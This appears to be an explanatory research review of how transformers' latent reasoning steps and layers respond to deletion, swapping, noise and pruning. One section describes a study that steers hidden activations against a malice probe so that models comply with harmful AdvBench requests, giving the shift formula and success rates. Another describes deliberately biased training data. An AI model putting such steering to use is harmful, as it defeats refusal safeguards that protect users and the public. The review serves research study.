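# Redundancy in multi-step latent computation and the robustness of transformers to activation noise

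## How latent computation is perturbed and measured

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, produces a long series of intermediate vectors between reading text and outputting a word. The processing in these vectors is called latent computation. To find out what a vector contributes, researchers delete it, overwrite it or add random noise to it, then let the rest of the model run and check the answer. The answer often stays the same. This may be because another part of the model holds the same information, which would make the altered part redundant, or because the altered part had no influence to begin with. An unchanged answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Most experiments on latent reasoning steps use small models, with about 0.1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their results may not carry over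 to larger ones.

### The residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a vector of d numbers, its embedding. From there on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which one block after another adds its output:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

x(l) is the stream on entry to block l, and f(x(l)) is what the block computes from it. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Each layer consists of one attention block and one MLP block. Much of the work on latent reasoning relies on GPT-2, an old and small model. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) uses the version with 124 million parameters, 12 layers and d = 768. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a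 probability for every possible next token.

The addition in the formula already makes transformers more robust to perturbation. If a researcher removes a block, the next block still receives the stream with every earlier contribution in it. In a chain of layers without this addition, the next layer would receive nothing.

Each block first normalises its input. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, giving it a length of √d. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean first. Both then apply learned weights. Multiplying the whole stream by ten leaves the block's normalised input unchanged, so the block's computation depends on the stream's direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) infers that changing a component's direction should matter more than changing its size, as long as the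 change in size does not destroy the state outright. Length still matters indirectly, because the block adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

### Steps in depth and steps in sequence

A transformer can compute in several steps across its layers or across positions in the sequence. In the first case, each layer builds on the output of earlier layers within one forward pass, and some models add steps by running the same layers several times. In the second, the model produces a hidden vector at one position and uses it as the input at the next, so later positions can attend to all the earlier steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, call these depth-based and width-based. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) uses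 "vertical" and "horizontal" for much the same distinction.

Models trained to reason in the second way are called latent reasoning models, and each vector that goes back in is a latent step. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Coconut (chain of continuous thought), which was developed at Meta. Coconut modifies chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before the answer by picking a word at each position and taking that word's embedding as its next input. In a latent step, Coconut feeds a vector back in without picking a word.

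In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test questions, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the model must calculate how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. GPT-2, trained with Coconut, processes the question and then a special token that marks the start of latent reasoning. At that token's position, the last layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers. The final normalisation limits the vector's size, and the program feeds it back as the input embedding for the next position. Another pass through the 12 layers produces a second vector, which becomes the input at the following position. After feeding in six vectors, the program inserts an end marker, and the model returns to ordinary text and writes 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe matched the vectors against the model's vocabulary, the top word was 30 for the second vector and 40 for the fifth, which are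 the two intermediate results.

With six latent positions, the longest path from question to answer runs through 84 layers (seven passes of 12), compared with 12 for a direct answer. Information does not have to take this path, because the end marker can attend directly to the question and to each latent position.

Hao and colleagues start with a model that reasons in words and, in stage k of training, replace the first k written steps with latent ones. For arithmetic they use two vectors per written step and three stages, which gives six latent vectors by the final stage. The loss covers only the text after the latent steps, so it trains the vectors to help predict that text but doesn't specify what each one should contain.

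Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, removed the training stages. Their method, also called CODI, trains one model jointly as a teacher, which writes out the reasoning, and as a student, which takes six latent steps and then answers. An extra loss term pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's at every layer, but only at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". At inference, a CODI model runs like a Coconut model except that each vector passes through a two-layer MLP and a normalisation before being fed back. As in Coconut, the training signal is applied at the end of the chain, which is why Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, class both methods as weakly supervised.

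### Ways of intervening

Deletion is the bluntest intervention, and it tests whether the model can do without a step. Deleting a block means setting f to zero. Deleting latent steps means running the model with fewer of them, and Cui and colleagues reduce the number to zero.

Early stopping tests how soon the answer is available by keeping only the first k latent steps and inserting the end marker right after them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measure the first match, when the answer first agrees with that of the full run, and the stable match, from which the answer no longer changes. If a model answers 30, 70, 40, 70, 70, 70 and 70 when stopped after 0 to 6 steps, the first match comes after one step and the stable match after three. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, count the share of questions for which the correct answer has appeared by step k. This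 share cannot fall as k increases, even if the model later drops the correct answer. Coconut's training stages teach the model to write out in words any steps the latent part has not covered, so an early stop tests the latent steps alone only if the answer follows immediately.

Zeroing overwrites one vector with zeros and leaves the others in place. Li and colleagues do this to one latent step at a time and recompute every later step from the altered state. Zeroing cuts the feedback link but leaves the extra computation, because the model still runs all its layers at that position, and attention there still reaches the question and the earlier steps. A vector of zeros is also unlike anything in the model's training, so a changed answer could come from the unfamiliar input as well as from lost content. Li and colleagues list this among their limitations. As a check, they also tried replacing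 the vector with an average, or with an average plus noise.

Swapping avoids giving the model an unusual vector. The researcher replaces a latent vector with the one the model computed at the same step for another question, so only the content is wrong. If Carmen's total stays at 70 when the second vector comes from a problem about lawn mowing, the answer did not depend on the information about crosswords in the original vector. It may still have depended on something that all second vectors share. This is probably the case when zeroing a step's vector changes the answer but swapping it does not.

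Patching tests whether a state from a clean run can repair a corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean question and stores its states, then runs it on a corrupted version (for example, with 4 crosswords, which changes the answer from 70 to 80) and copies a single clean state into the second run. If the answer moves back to 70, that state is sufficient to carry the difference between the two questions. The other interventions mostly test whether a state is necessary, and a state can be sufficient without being necessary. Cywiński and colleagues applied patching to the latent steps of CODI, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) applies a related method, causal tracing, to GPT-2 and Llama models.

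To disturb the residual stream by an adjustable amount, researchers add Gaussian noise, a random vector with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) instead rotates the stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction and holds its norm (its length) constant, so any effect must come from the direction. It measures the response at the second-to-last layer to leave as many layers as possible in between. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moves the stream in small steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another. Both papers' methods test how far a state can move before the output responds, and whether some directions matter more than others.

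### How much noise is a lot

Two formulas turn a noise setting into something comparable across experiments. A noise vector ε in d dimensions has squared entries that average s², so its norm is

‖ε‖ ≈ s√d

and for d in the hundreds the approximation is good to a few per cent. A random direction in so many dimensions is also nearly at right angles to any given vector x, so the two norms combine by Pythagoras. After normalisation, the share of the original signal is therefore

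r = ‖x‖ / ‖x + ε‖ ≈ ‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + s²d)

This r is also the cosine of the angle between the old vector and the new one. To a block that normalises its input, Gaussian noise is a rotation in a random direction. Cui and colleagues measured an average norm of 24.42 for latent vectors in GPT-2, where √768 ≈ 27.7, which gives:

| s | Norm of the noise | Signal's share r | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 6° |
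| 1 | 27.7 | 0.66 | 49° |
| 10 | 277 | 0.09 | 85° |
| 100 | 2,771 | 0.009 | 89.5° |

At a standard deviation of 1, the noise vector is already longer than the signal, which has a norm of 24. The last row is the setting Cui and colleagues used in their own test to try to destroy the latent state. In Llama 3.2 1B, where d is 2,048 and the average norm is 44.08, the same setting leaves a share of about 0.01. These shares apply only to the perturbed position. The end marker has its own residual stream, which damage from a latent position can enter only through attention.

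Another weakness of Gaussian noise as a test is that it is equally strong in all directions, while real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A model may therefore tolerate random noise only because the noise lies along directions in which activations vary little. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes using a baseline closer to real data, the difference between two actual activations, neither of which is the one under test.

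### Reading the result

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the most common measure and the coarsest. With 500 test questions and an accuracy near 79 per cent, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* therefore compares runs with and without latent steps using McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other.

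The flip rate is the share of questions whose final answer changes in any way:

Flip(t) = (number of answers that differ from the undisturbed run after an intervention at step t) / (number of questions)

The flip rate can be high even when accuracy is unchanged. If 50 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and another 50 change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 10 per cent. The rate is higher if some wrong answers also change to other wrong answers.

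KL divergence picks up changes that leave the answer as it was. For an output distribution p before the intervention and q after it,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i))

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the model gives one answer 90 per cent and its rival 10, and after the intervention 60 and 40. The first answer still wins and nothing flips, yet the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.5 + 0.1 · ln 0.25 ≈ 0.23. Zero would mean that the two distributions are identical. Li and colleagues feed the model the correct answer token by token and average the divergence over those tokens, which keeps the randomness of sampling out of the measurement.

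### The test tasks

Four tasks recur in the experiments. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems like Carmen's. Researchers train on an enlarged version that adds problems generated by GPT-4 and replaces the written reasoning with bare equations. PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories. In PrOntoQA, the model judges whether a statement is true or false by following a chain of rules such as "Zumpuses are gorpuses". Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require more search. One of its questions lists 23 facts and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a lempus because he is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The facts in each ProsQA question form a directed graph, with 23 nodes and 36 connections on average, and only one of the two categories is reachable from the starting node, which is Tom in this example. CommonsenseQA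 has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as what Google Maps and similar services have replaced (an atlas).

| Task | Answer | Chance level | Training examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | a number | near 0% | 385,620 | 1,319 |
| PrOntoQA | true or false | 50% | 9,000 | 800 |
| ProsQA | one of two categories | 50% | 17,886 | 500 |
| CommonsenseQA | one of five options | 20% | 8,096 | 1,221 |

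Chance is a lenient baseline for the accuracy that remains after perturbation. A better baseline is the accuracy of a model trained only on questions and answers, without reasoning steps. Hao and colleagues report that GPT-2 trained this way scores 16.5 per cent on GSM8K, 76.7 per cent on ProsQA and 93.8 per cent on PrOntoQA, so latent steps have much less room to improve accuracy on the two logic tasks.

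### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose a researcher damages Carmen's second latent vector and the model still answers 70. The model may have computed the vector but not used it, getting the answer from the question by a shorter route. A layer can be unused in the same way. Alternatively, the vector may be redundant, meaning that it does contribute but something else can supply the same contribution once it is gone. For example, if the output is the larger of two numbers a and b, both 70, removing either one leaves the output at 70. Testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although removing both eliminates the 70. By contrast, removing an unused part would make no difference, whatever else had been removed.

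If the damage was noise, there are two more possible explanations. Later layers may remove some of it by pushing the disturbed state back towards where it would have been. Or they may only dilute it, because each block adds its own output to the residual stream, making the vector longer while the noise stays the same size.

Accuracy and the flip rate stay unchanged in all four cases. Distinguishing them requires a second intervention, such as removing several parts together or tracking the disturbance from layer to layer. The four can also occur together in one model. For example, a latent step may be idle on ProsQA and have a backup on GSM8K, while noise may shrink on both tasks for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

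## The view that latent reasoning steps are bypassed

When a model still answers correctly without its latent steps, the simplest explanation is that it never needed them and computed the answer directly from the question, which researchers call a shortcut. The evidence for shortcuts is good on one kind of logic puzzle and mixed on arithmetic, and some of the best-known experiments show less than claimed.

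### Why training leaves room for a shortcut

Call the question x, the latent vectors z and the correct answer y. In the final stage of Coconut's training, the model in effect minimises

loss = −log p(y | x, z)

The question enters this formula twice: the model computes z from x, and it can also see x when it answers. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, point out that an objective of this form allows a model for which

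p(y | x, z) = p(y | x, z′)

whichever questions the latent vectors z and z′ came from. Such a model gives the same total for Carmen's puzzles with her own vectors or with those from a problem about lawn mowing. Training the vectors to match the written reasoning does not rule this out. The extra loss term controls what z contains, but the answer can still ignore it.

The objective doesn't favour the shortcut either, so something else must explain why models learn it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, suggest that the shortcut is learned faster, because gradient descent first picks up whatever predicts the answer most easily, often something superficial in the question. They describe their account as largely speculative. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) draws on earlier work for another explanation, that training in stages or by distillation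 can build the written reasoning into the model's weights, after which the model can go directly from question to answer. Latent training would then still improve the model, but the latent steps would contribute nothing when it answers.

### Steering and swapping latent steps

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on PrOntoQA. They compared runs with written reasoning against runs with five latent steps.

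Their first test tries to make the models comply with harmful requests from a dataset called AdvBench. At each layer, a linear classifier (a probe) estimates from a hidden vector e the probability P(e) that the request is malicious. Zhang and colleagues then look for the smallest shift that lowers this estimate to a threshold P₀:

minimise |ε| subject to P(e + εv) ≤ P₀ and ‖v‖ = 1

If P(e) is a logistic function of w·e + b, the shortest shift runs directly against w, and its length is

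|ε| = (w·e + b − ln(P₀/(1 − P₀))) / ‖w‖

GPT-4o judges whether steering changes the output as intended. Steering written reasoning succeeds in 50 per cent of cases for Llama 3 8B, 58 per cent for Llama 2 7B, and 12 per cent for both Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B. Steering latent steps succeeds in 5, 0, 10 and 0 per cent of cases respectively. The two Llama models account for most of the difference. Qwen's two rates are only about 2 percentage points apart, and Falcon hardly responds even to steering of every generated token. The results are more consistent on PersonalityEdit, a dataset on which the aim is to give the model a cheerful persona. There, steering Qwen's written reasoning raises the success rate from 8 to 94 per cent, while steering its latent steps raises it from 7.5 to 9.5 per cent.

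The comparison is uneven, though. There are only five latent vectors to steer, while a written chain usually has many more tokens. Steering a written chain can also change the next word, which then becomes part of the model's input. And PrOntoQA problems don't require the latent steps to carry information about malice. Even if a probe can read a direction, the model may not use it to produce the answer, a problem that gradient-based tests try to avoid.

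Swapping reasoning steps between questions is more informative because it needs no probe. Zhang and colleagues swapped the steps between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and let the model continue from the swapped steps.

| Model | Accuracy, written reasoning swapped | Accuracy, latent steps swapped | Flip rate, written | Flip rate, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
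| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4% | 60.9 → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3% | 39.7 → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3% | 71.3 → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7% | 74.4 → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

MMLU questions have four options, so if answers followed the foreign reasoning, accuracy would fall to about 25 per cent and about 75 per cent of answers would change. Llama 2 and Falcon almost exactly match these values with written reasoning, but no model's accuracy changes by more than 3.4 points with latent steps.

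The flip rates show that the latent vectors affect the answers. In Llama 3, 17.9 per cent of answers changed, roughly a quarter of the rate expected if the answers depended completely on the vectors. Accuracy stayed at 61 per cent, so about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Vectors from the correct question helped no more than vectors from another question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps provide at most "a weak directional bias". Some of the flips may come from questions on which the model was nearly undecided, where any disturbance can change the answer.

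A bigger problem is the training data. The models learned to take latent steps on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false puzzles about invented categories, but the swap test used MMLU exam questions, which the latent steps were never trained to help with. The result therefore shows that the latent steps don't transfer to MMLU, which is weaker than showing that a model doesn't use them on the task it was trained for. A swap between PrOntoQA questions would test the stronger claim directly. The training was also short, with one epoch per stage instead of the five in the original recipe for logic puzzles, though Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models need fewer epochs.

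Swapping has the same limitation as zeroing, because the layers still run at the altered position and could recompute the original vector's contents from the question. Deleting the position rules this out.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on data containing a deliberate shortcut, and this time tested it on the same kind of question. In one experiment, they changed MMLU's answer options so that about 75 per cent of the correct answers in the training set were option C, but left the test set balanced. About 70 per cent of this model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30 per cent for a model trained on unaltered data. Overall accuracy fell only slightly.

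The model had clearly learned to prefer a letter. This shows that latent steps don't prevent a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they cause one. Both models in this comparison used Coconut, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same lopsided data might well teach the same preference.

The other experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a passage full of information related to the right answer, without identifying it as the answer. A model trained with these passages scored almost 100 per cent when the test passage favoured the right answer, 13 per cent without a passage and almost 0 when the passage favoured a wrong one. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60 per cent in all three cases.

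The timing somewhat supports the idea that the latent steps were responsible. After the first training epoch, which used only written reasoning, the planted wrong answers accounted for about 20 per cent of errors in the misleading test. From the second epoch on, when latent steps were introduced, the share was close to 100 per cent. But the second epoch was also another pass through the biased data, so the comparison needs a model trained for just as long with only written reasoning.

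### Removing the steps or replacing them with noise

Cui and colleagues avoided the mismatch between training and test by training GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K and ProsQA and testing them on the same tasks. Besides Coconut and CODI, they included two methods that they class as strongly supervised, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. SIM-CoT, built here on top of CODI, adds a loss that requires a decoder to recover the matching written step from each latent vector. CoLaR averages the representations of every five consecutive tokens in the written reasoning and trains the latent vectors to match these averages.

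Removing all latent steps made almost no difference to Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT on ProsQA. This is the best evidence for a bypass among these results, because it leaves no latent position where the model could recompute anything. It also fits the idea that the benefit of latent training comes from the trained weights. GPT-2 trained with Coconut scores 97.8 per cent with its latent steps and about as much without them, whereas Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 trained only on questions and answers reached 76.7 per cent. The steps matter more on GSM8K, where CODI in Llama drops from 55.6 per cent to around 30 without them.

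In a second test, Cui and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 100 after latent reasoning ended. In Llama 3.2 1B, the noise vector is about 103 times as long as the average latent vector (100 · √2,048 ≈ 4,525, against 44.08). Noise this large replaces the state, so a right answer afterwards is not evidence that the model can correct noise. The table shows accuracy before and after the noise was added.

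| Method | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6% | 99.4 → 99.4% | 34.1 → 3.8% | 97.8 → 89.0% |
| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5% | 100 → 99.6% | 43.6 → 8.9% | 80.8 → 80.8% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1% | 100 → 97.6% | 42.2 → 7.1% | 80.6 → 75.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2 → 3.3% | 98.2 → 60.9% | 18.4 → 2.8% | 77.5 → 46.8% |
| Written reasoning | 61.7 → 0.03% | 90.6 → 0.4% | 43.6 → 0.08% | 81.0 → 0% |

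For Coconut in GPT-2 on ProsQA, another table in the same paper gives 97.8 per cent after noise instead of 89.0. With either figure, the model keeps most of its accuracy.

The GSM8K columns don't fit the view that models generally bypass latent steps. In GPT-2, every latent method's accuracy falls below the 16.5 per cent that Hao and colleagues measured for a GPT-2 trained without any reasoning. In Llama, about half of CODI's accuracy survives, so a shortcut may work for only some questions. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* similarly objects that earlier work treats the use of latent steps as all or nothing.

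It is also unclear how much of the latent chain the noise destroyed. Cui and colleagues describe adding it to "the embedding corresponding to the latent token", after the model has computed its states at the earlier latent positions. In what they call the same intervention on written reasoning, they disturb only the token immediately before the answer. If the latent test also changes only one position, the earlier vectors remain clean and the model can still use them to answer. Correct answers that survive the noise would then be compatible with redundancy between the steps. On ProsQA, the deletion test resolves this uncertainty. For CODI in Llama on GSM8K, deletion and noise leave nearly the same accuracy (around 30 and 27.5 per cent), which suggests that most of the surviving answers come from the question.

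In the last row of the table, the noise broke text generation, so the contrast is probably not decisive. Guessing between ProsQA's two categories would still give about 50 per cent, so accuracies of 0.4 and 0 per cent mean that the models almost never produced a usable answer. The likely reason is that the noisy token directly precedes the answer, so the state that predicts the next word is itself mostly noise. In the latent methods, an undamaged end marker separates the noise from the answer. The collapse therefore doesn't measure how much the answer depended on the written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' swap is better evidence on that point, because the foreign reasoning is still readable text.

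### Why CoLaR is the exception

CoLaR is the only latent method that loses most of its advantage over guessing on ProsQA. Its accuracy there falls to 60.9 per cent in Llama and 46.8 per cent in GPT-2 with noise, and is about 50 per cent with no latent steps. On GSM8K, its accuracy without latent steps is close to zero. Cui and colleagues attribute this to its stricter training signal. Because CoLaR is trained to match compressed versions of the written tokens, its latent vectors must contain information about the intermediate reasoning, and the model is less likely to learn a direct mapping from question to answer.

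Training the vectors to contain the written steps can't fully explain why CoLaR depends more on its latent steps, since SIM-CoT does this too, yet keeps 97.6 per cent on ProsQA under noise in Llama. We would expect this from Wei and colleagues' argument about the loss, because supervising a vector's content doesn't force the answer to use it. The difference may come from CODI's distillation, which SIM-CoT keeps in the version tested here. This distillation pulls the state just before the answer towards the teacher's and may train a direct route from question to answer. CoLaR instead learns to continue a shortened version of the written chain. This is a guess, because Cui and colleagues don't vary these ingredients separately. CoLaR is also less accurate. In Llama it solves 25.2 per cent of GSM8K, less than half of CODI's score.

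In an appendix, Cui and colleagues try to remove the shortcut from Coconut. They mix examples from earlier training stages into later ones, and in the early stages they apply the loss only to the next reasoning step, so that the model sees the final answer less often. With both changes, GPT-2 scores 93.6 per cent on ProsQA, and noise reduces this to 4.4 per cent. With either change alone, it still scores 94 to 95 per cent under noise. They conclude that the combined changes largely remove the shortcut. But 4.4 per cent is again far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the noise seems to have disrupted the output as well. The result shows that noise at the latent position now affects the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer uses the reasoning stored there.

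### Latent slots without latent content

Wei and colleagues separate these two possibilities. They study visual latent reasoning, in which a program renders the written reasoning as an image and the model learns to produce latent states that match an encoding of that image. Render-of-Thought (RoT) uses 32 continuous vectors, while DLR-SFT uses six discrete codes from a finite codebook in these tests. On 300 GSM8K problems, Wei and colleagues replaced the latent states with those from another problem, with one constant sequence, or with random vectors of the same norm. They also deleted the latent slots and, in a separate test, hid the question from the model at the answering stage. CALR is their own method.

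| Intervention | RoT | DLR-SFT | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| States from another problem | 42.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| One constant sequence | 43.0% | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.0% | 52.0% | 1.7% |
| Slots deleted | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Question hidden when answering | 2.0% | 1.0% | 61.9% |

RoT needs its latent slots but not their content. It solves almost no problems without the slots, but replacing their vectors with those from another problem leaves 98 per cent of its answers unchanged. DLR-SFT fails without the question but needs neither the slots nor their content, so it bypasses the latent steps in the plain sense of the word, though Wei and colleagues used their own reproduction of DLR-SFT.

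A separate decoder recovered 53 per cent of the current problem's arithmetic steps from the ignored codes in DLR-SFT. When Wei and colleagues matched the same decoded text against a different problem, the figure was 13 per cent. Decoding a correct intermediate result from a latent state therefore does not prove that the model uses it. The decoder recovered only 1 per cent of the steps from RoT, which does need its slots.

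In RoT, a constant sequence restores full accuracy, so a drop under deletion or noise does not by itself show that a model depends on latent reasoning. Some of the accuracy that CODI and Coconut lose under noise in Cui and colleagues' GSM8K experiments may likewise reflect missing or unfamiliar input, and a swap on the same models would show how much. Wei and colleagues call RoT's vectors interchangeable control signals, but this does not rule out useful computation at those positions, because the layers there still attend to the question when the input is constant.

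Other visual models show similar behaviour. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found that in three such models, the latent vectors become highly similar to one another as reasoning continues, and also across different inputs. Swapping nearly identical vectors can hardly change an answer. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four architectures and in every case found at least one uninformative replacement that kept accuracy roughly the same, though other replacements may still have lowered it.

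*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) extends the evidence to a larger model, Qwen3-14B, trained to suggest chess moves after four latent steps. On 100 test positions, 48 per cent of its moves were legal. Replacing every latent vector with the average from 30 other boards, or with random vectors of the same norm, left the figure at 48 per cent. Deleting the slots reduced it to 44 per cent, and filling them with zeros reduced it to 1 per cent. Zeros did far more harm than deletion, which suggests that the unfamiliar input caused the damage. After reinforcement learning, 58 per cent of moves were legal, and the pattern was the same. When this later test was repeated on 1,000 positions, deleting the slots caused a small but statistically significant drop.

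The chess result suggests that bypassing isn't confined to very small models, though it comes from one model and a task it performs poorly. Its moves matched the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish about 10 per cent of the time, which Kshirsagar gives as the rate for random legal moves. If the model can't find good moves, the experiment has little chance of showing that latent steps are useful. Experiments with early stopping and matched training data test whether harder problems make the steps necessary.

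*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* uses a stricter test of whether latent thoughts carry content than accuracy alone. It injects the latent thought from a paired "twin" question and counts how often the answer changes to the twin's, which mere disturbance would rarely cause. Accuracy also falls when the thoughts are zeroed or when only the question is provided.

CALR shows that a different training method can prevent this bypass. During training, a separate copy of the model has to produce the answer from the latent vectors without seeing the question, so the model cannot meet the training objective while ignoring them. Swapping the vectors after training reduces accuracy from 64.3 to 1.4 per cent, even though the question is still visible. Wei and colleagues also replaced the second of four latent blocks with one from a problem that had a different intermediate result,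 then let the model generate the remaining blocks. In two sets of 120 problems, 75 and 80 per cent of the answers matched the result of applying the original problem's remaining operations to the other problem's intermediate result. Without regenerating the later blocks, only 0.8 per cent did.

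## The view that later layers add little new computation

As with latent steps, it is unclear whether each layer adds new computation. A model with 80 layers may compute in 80 successive stages, or it may finish most of its computation by layer 40 and use the remaining layers to adjust the probabilities of the next word. Researchers can delete many late layers without changing multiple-choice scores much, which fits the second possibility. But these deletions reduce performance on arithmetic and free-form writing far more, so late layers are not redundant in general.

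### Deleting, swapping and pruning layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped two adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. The exceptions were deleting the first layer and, in Pythia, swapping the last two, both of which wrecked the predictions. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, so a middle layer's contribution seems to matter more than its exact position.

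Lad and colleagues propose four stages. Early layers join word pieces into words and names, and the next group builds up features of the text. From about the midpoint, many components together turn these features into candidate next words, and the last layers suppress unsuitable candidates. The stages are a hypothesis, and their boundaries are blurred. Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first half of the layers, this prediction hardly moves towards the final one. If many components then contribute to the choice of next word, losing a layer makes little difference because parallel paths compensate for it, even though the layer was doing computation.

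Removing many layers together is a harder test. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of n layers that turns the residual stream the least, using the angular distance

d = (1/π) · arccos( x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) )

which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. They deleted this block, connected the layers on either side, and optionally "healed" the join by fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. As they removed more layers, accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and about 20 per cent in the Qwen models. With half of the layers gone, the removed layers can't have been covering for one another,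 although the remaining ones might hold a backup. Healing could also have let the remaining weights take over lost work, but it improved MMLU only modestly.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored each layer by 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output, then removed the lowest-scoring layers without retraining. The last layer was an exception to the view that later layers add little. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.60 to 13.37. Almost all of this increase came from the MLP block. Removing only that block raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only attention raised it to 7.65.

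### What pruned models lose

Pruning damages other abilities sooner than it lowers MMLU scores. In Llama 2 70B, Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Scores on MMLU with written reasoning stayed flat, which they take to mean that deep layers matter for reasoning, not just for producing many tokens. That comparison is weak because written reasoning lowered even the intact model's MMLU score, from about 69 per cent to 43 per cent, so the test can hardly show how much pruning damages such reasoning.

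The ShortGPT results include XSum, where the model writes summaries. Each row shows scores before and after Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters.

| Model | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

After pruning, Llama 2 7B kept nearly all of its exam score but lost the ability to summarise. The 13-billion-parameter models kept much more of that ability, so the effect of pruning depends on model size. The paper is inconsistent about one of these models, the pruned Llama 2 13B, for which its introduction gives an MMLU score of 52.2.

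*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines this gap question by question, using items that the intact model could answer with or without answer choices. After pruning, the model often failed to produce the answer but still selected it from a list. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how much of a model's ability survives pruning.

Long answers can fail because small errors accumulate from word to word. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) rules this out for arithmetic by testing only the first token of the answer, on 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Accuracy still dropped substantially when layers were removed, so pruning had damaged the calculation itself. But removing layers near the middle did the most damage, so this result doesn't show that the last quarter of a model calculates anything.

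According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2026) found that which layers appear redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to identify them.

### What later layers contribute

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, traced where each layer's output has an effect. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and focused on mathematics because earlier pruning work had found that removing layers hurt it most. Most of the measurements come from only ten GSM8K problems.

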